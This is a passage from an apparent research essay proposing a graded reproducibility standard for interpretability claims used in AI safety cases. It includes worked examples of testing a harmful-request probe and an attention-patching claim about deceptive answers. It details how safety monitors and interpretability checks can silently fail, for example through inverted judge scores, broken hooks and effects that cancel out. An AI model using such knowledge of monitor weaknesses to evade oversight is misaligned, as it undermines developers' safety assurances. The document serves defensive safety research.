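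Li and colleagues also compared their probes with a large language model acting as a judge, but their code inverted the judge's scores, and this error passed the gates too. On Qwen3-8B, the judge had an apparent AUROC of 0.150, which gave the probe an apparent advantage of 0.818. With the scores corrected, the judge's AUROC was 0.938 and the probe's advantage fell to 0.030. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so a value as low as 0.150 was already a sign of a possible error.

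Passing a test for shortcuts can also give false assurance. Rewording the prompts lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.7 points, well within the limit of 15, but it left in place the item numbers that were correlated with the labels, so the probe could still have used them as a shortcut.

Fixing the thresholds in advance still helped. Li and colleagues later made five sets of amendments, and in one they disclosed that their software had allowed larger losses of capability than the plan did, up to 15% on a coding test where the plan's limit was 2%. Because the original limits were on record, readers can see the discrepancy and check that Llama's results pass under both sets of limits.

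The pass marks are mostly judgement calls, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. This lends some support to the objection that it's too early for standards, because a young field could lock in bad ones. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, and where guidelines develop from recurring problems. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

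The platform that Lan and colleagues propose would trace each claim to the results and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be false, everyone following the claim would get a warning. Mitra's November 2026 note, which withdrew support for the results of a probe paper, is the kind of event that should trigger a warning. Without tracing, a safety case that cited the paper in October could keep citing it for years. The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues say it would depend on active users they haven't found.

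### What medical imaging did

In radiomics, which extracts numerical features such as texture from medical scans, different programs also gave different values for the same named feature. In 2016 researchers founded the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative to fix this, and 25 teams ran their own software on the same test images.

*Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* reports how well teams agreed on the values of 169 features. On an artificial test image, fewer than three teams agreed on 76.8% of the features at first, but by the end at least six teams agreed on 95.1% of them. In a second phase, 15 teams processed a real lung scan. Agreement was weak for 65.4% of the features at first and strong for 90.6% by the end.

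*Integrating radiomics into holomics for personalised oncology* reports that agreement often took several rounds of discussion, debugging and rewriting. The best argument for a second implementation is that the comparison made the teams find their bugs and the gaps in their definitions. The initiative settled how to compute each feature without having to settle which features are useful to doctors. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree on reference values for small networks now and leave the choice of baseline open. The toy network from the first section could be one of these networks, listed with its exact integrated gradients score for each baseline.

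Brain imaging offers a precedent for varying the analysis. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* describes a project in which 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people and gave varying answers to the same nine yes-or-no questions about brain activity. The paper itself successfully reproduced an EEG study with different software, so changing the software doesn't always change the findings.

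Few developers could recruit 70 teams, but they can do much of the same work with software. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical analysis pipelines on scans of 1,080 people and released the results. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* makes explicit that such a sweep treats every pipeline as correct, so a developer has to look for bugs first. Otherwise, a broken patching script that reports zero effect would count as another reassuring result.

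### A graded standard

No published standard combines these parts. The standard below draws on the proposals and on the failures described in earlier sections, and no organization has adopted or tested it. It has six requirements, and how many apply depends on how much the safety case relies on the claim.

To find out how much a safety case depends on a claim, the developer removes the claim and asks whether the conclusion still holds. Removing a background claim makes no difference. A supporting claim is one of several lines of evidence, so removing it would weaken the conclusion. Without a critical claim, the conclusion no longer holds.

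| Requirement | What the developer does | A fault it can catch | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Lists every setting, including library version, number format and token position | Two teams unknowingly use different baselines | All claims |
| Known-answer tests | Runs the same code where the right result is known | A hook never runs | All claims |
| Null controls | Runs the method where there is nothing to find | An effect is no larger than chance | Supporting and critical |
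| Sweep of defensible settings | Repeats the test with other choices that a competent researcher might make | An effect appears with only one corruption | Supporting and critical |
| Per-example agreement | Compares the results prompt by prompt | Changes cancel in the average | Supporting and critical |
| Independent second implementation | Has someone else write the code from the specification | A bug, or a step missing from the specification | Critical only |

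For a critical claim, the developer should also write down in advance which results would count as failure, and an outside reviewer should be able to inspect the materials. If the developer can't allow that inspection even in confidence, the claim should be treated only as background. This applies the rule for the restricted tier to interpretability.

Meeting these standards can be expensive, but the least expensive requirements provide much of the benefit. In the previous section's example, a 20% chance that a test was silently broken left a 3.1% chance of a dangerous goal after a null finding. If known-answer tests catch four out of five such faults, that 3.1% falls to 1.6%, not far above the 1.2% for a test that is certain to work.

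A second implementation takes much more work, so the standard requires one only for critical claims. AI agents can now write much of the code, but if the same model writes both versions, both may contain the same misinterpretation of the specification. A person or a different model should therefore write the second one.

### A probe claim

Suppose a company writes that its probe flags at least 90% of harmful requests and no more than 1% of harmless ones. The probe reads the last token of the prompt. Other safeguards exist, so this is a supporting claim and must meet the first five requirements.

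The claim concerns one finished probe, so the company doesn't have to try other layers or training seeds. The sweep should cover what will change in service, such as the batch size, the inference engine and the graphics card. These results would make the claim fail:

| Requirement | Result that fails the claim |
|---|---|
| Full specification | The company can't say which number format or inference engine it tested |
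| Known-answer tests | The monitor misses a planted request that it should flag, or treats an undefined score (NaN) as safe |
| Null controls | A probe trained on shuffled labels still beats chance, or the catch rate falls below 90% once harmful and harmless requests have similar lengths |
| Sweep | Either rate misses its target in any configuration that the company uses |
| Per-example agreement | Fewer than 90% of harmful requests are caught in every configuration |

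The last condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the company tests 1,000 harmful requests and the probe catches 930 in one configuration. In another, it misses seven of those but catches five new ones, for a total of 928. It catches only 923 requests in both configurations. The 95% confidence interval for that 92.3% rate runs from about 90.5% to 93.8%, so the claim just passes. With only 200 test requests and the same catch rate, the interval would extend well below 90%.

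Khatri recommends this example-by-example comparison for activation monitors, and the same experiments suggest that a probe like this one could pass. With the false positive rate held at 1%, changing the configuration shifted the true positive rate by at most 0.34 percentage points. The tasks in those experiments were easier than most safety monitoring, so the company would have to measure its own probe.

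Passing would support only a claim about detecting requests. If the company also claimed in the safety case that the probe predicts whether the model will comply, it would have to test the probe on harmful requests alone.

### A patching claim

The developer in the first section reported that a component does not drive deceptive answers. Suppose the component is one attention head and the safety case would fail without the claim. All six requirements then apply.

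Writing the specification already narrows the claim to one that a reader can check, unlike the original. For example, the new claim might be that, on 500 named prompts, patching the head changes the gap between the scores of the honest and deceptive answers by less than 5% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

For the known-answer test, the developer edits a copy of the model so that this head pushes toward the deceptive answer just strongly enough to exceed the 5% cutoff, then runs the usual code on that copy. If the code misses the effect, the claim fails, because the code can't detect what it is supposed to rule out.

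The null control patches in the head's value from another prompt of the same kind, which should leave the answer unchanged. This shows how much the score moves for irrelevant reasons. If it often moves by 5% or more, the cutoff is too fine for the method and the claim fails.

The sweep could cover five ways of patching. Three replace a value in the clean run with one from a corrupted prompt, an average, or zeros. The other two restore the clean value in runs on two kinds of corrupted prompt. Testing all five at three token positions makes 15 set-ups and 7,500 patched runs, and each run gives both a score difference and a probability. This takes little compute compared with an exact search over every edge, even in GPT-2 small.

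If any set-up gives an effect above the cutoff, the broad claim fails. The developer can still make a narrower claim that names the conditions under which the effect was small. People will disagree about which settings are defensible, since setting activations to zero, for example, can put a model in states it never normally reaches. The developer should therefore publish the list of settings before seeing the results, and an outside reviewer should be able to add to it.

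An average effect near zero also isn't enough to support the claim that the head doesn't matter. Patching might widen the gap by 20% on 50 of 500 prompts, narrow it by 20% on another 50 and do nothing on the rest. The average would be zero even though the head matters on a fifth of the prompts. The claim fails if the effect exceeds the cutoff on clearly more prompts than in the null control.

Two implementations can agree because both are broken. For example, if neither program's hook runs, both report zero for this head. The two teams should therefore compare scores for all the heads, including some with large effects, and run the edited model through both programs. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the claim fails until someone finds the cause.

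Even a head that passes all of these tests may contribute to deception. Suppose the model deceives only when head A is active together with either B or C. Every test of B on its own will then correctly show no effect. Disabling B in a clean run changes nothing because A and C are still active, and restoring B in a corrupted run changes nothing because A is still off.

The developer can find B's role by disabling B and C together. Testing B with each of the other 143 heads in a 144-head model takes 71,500 patched runs for one set-up with 500 prompts. This is feasible in a small model, but the number of possible groups quickly becomes too large to test as more heads are included in each group. If the developer has tested only single heads, they should state in the safety case that changing B alone has little effect on deceptive answers.
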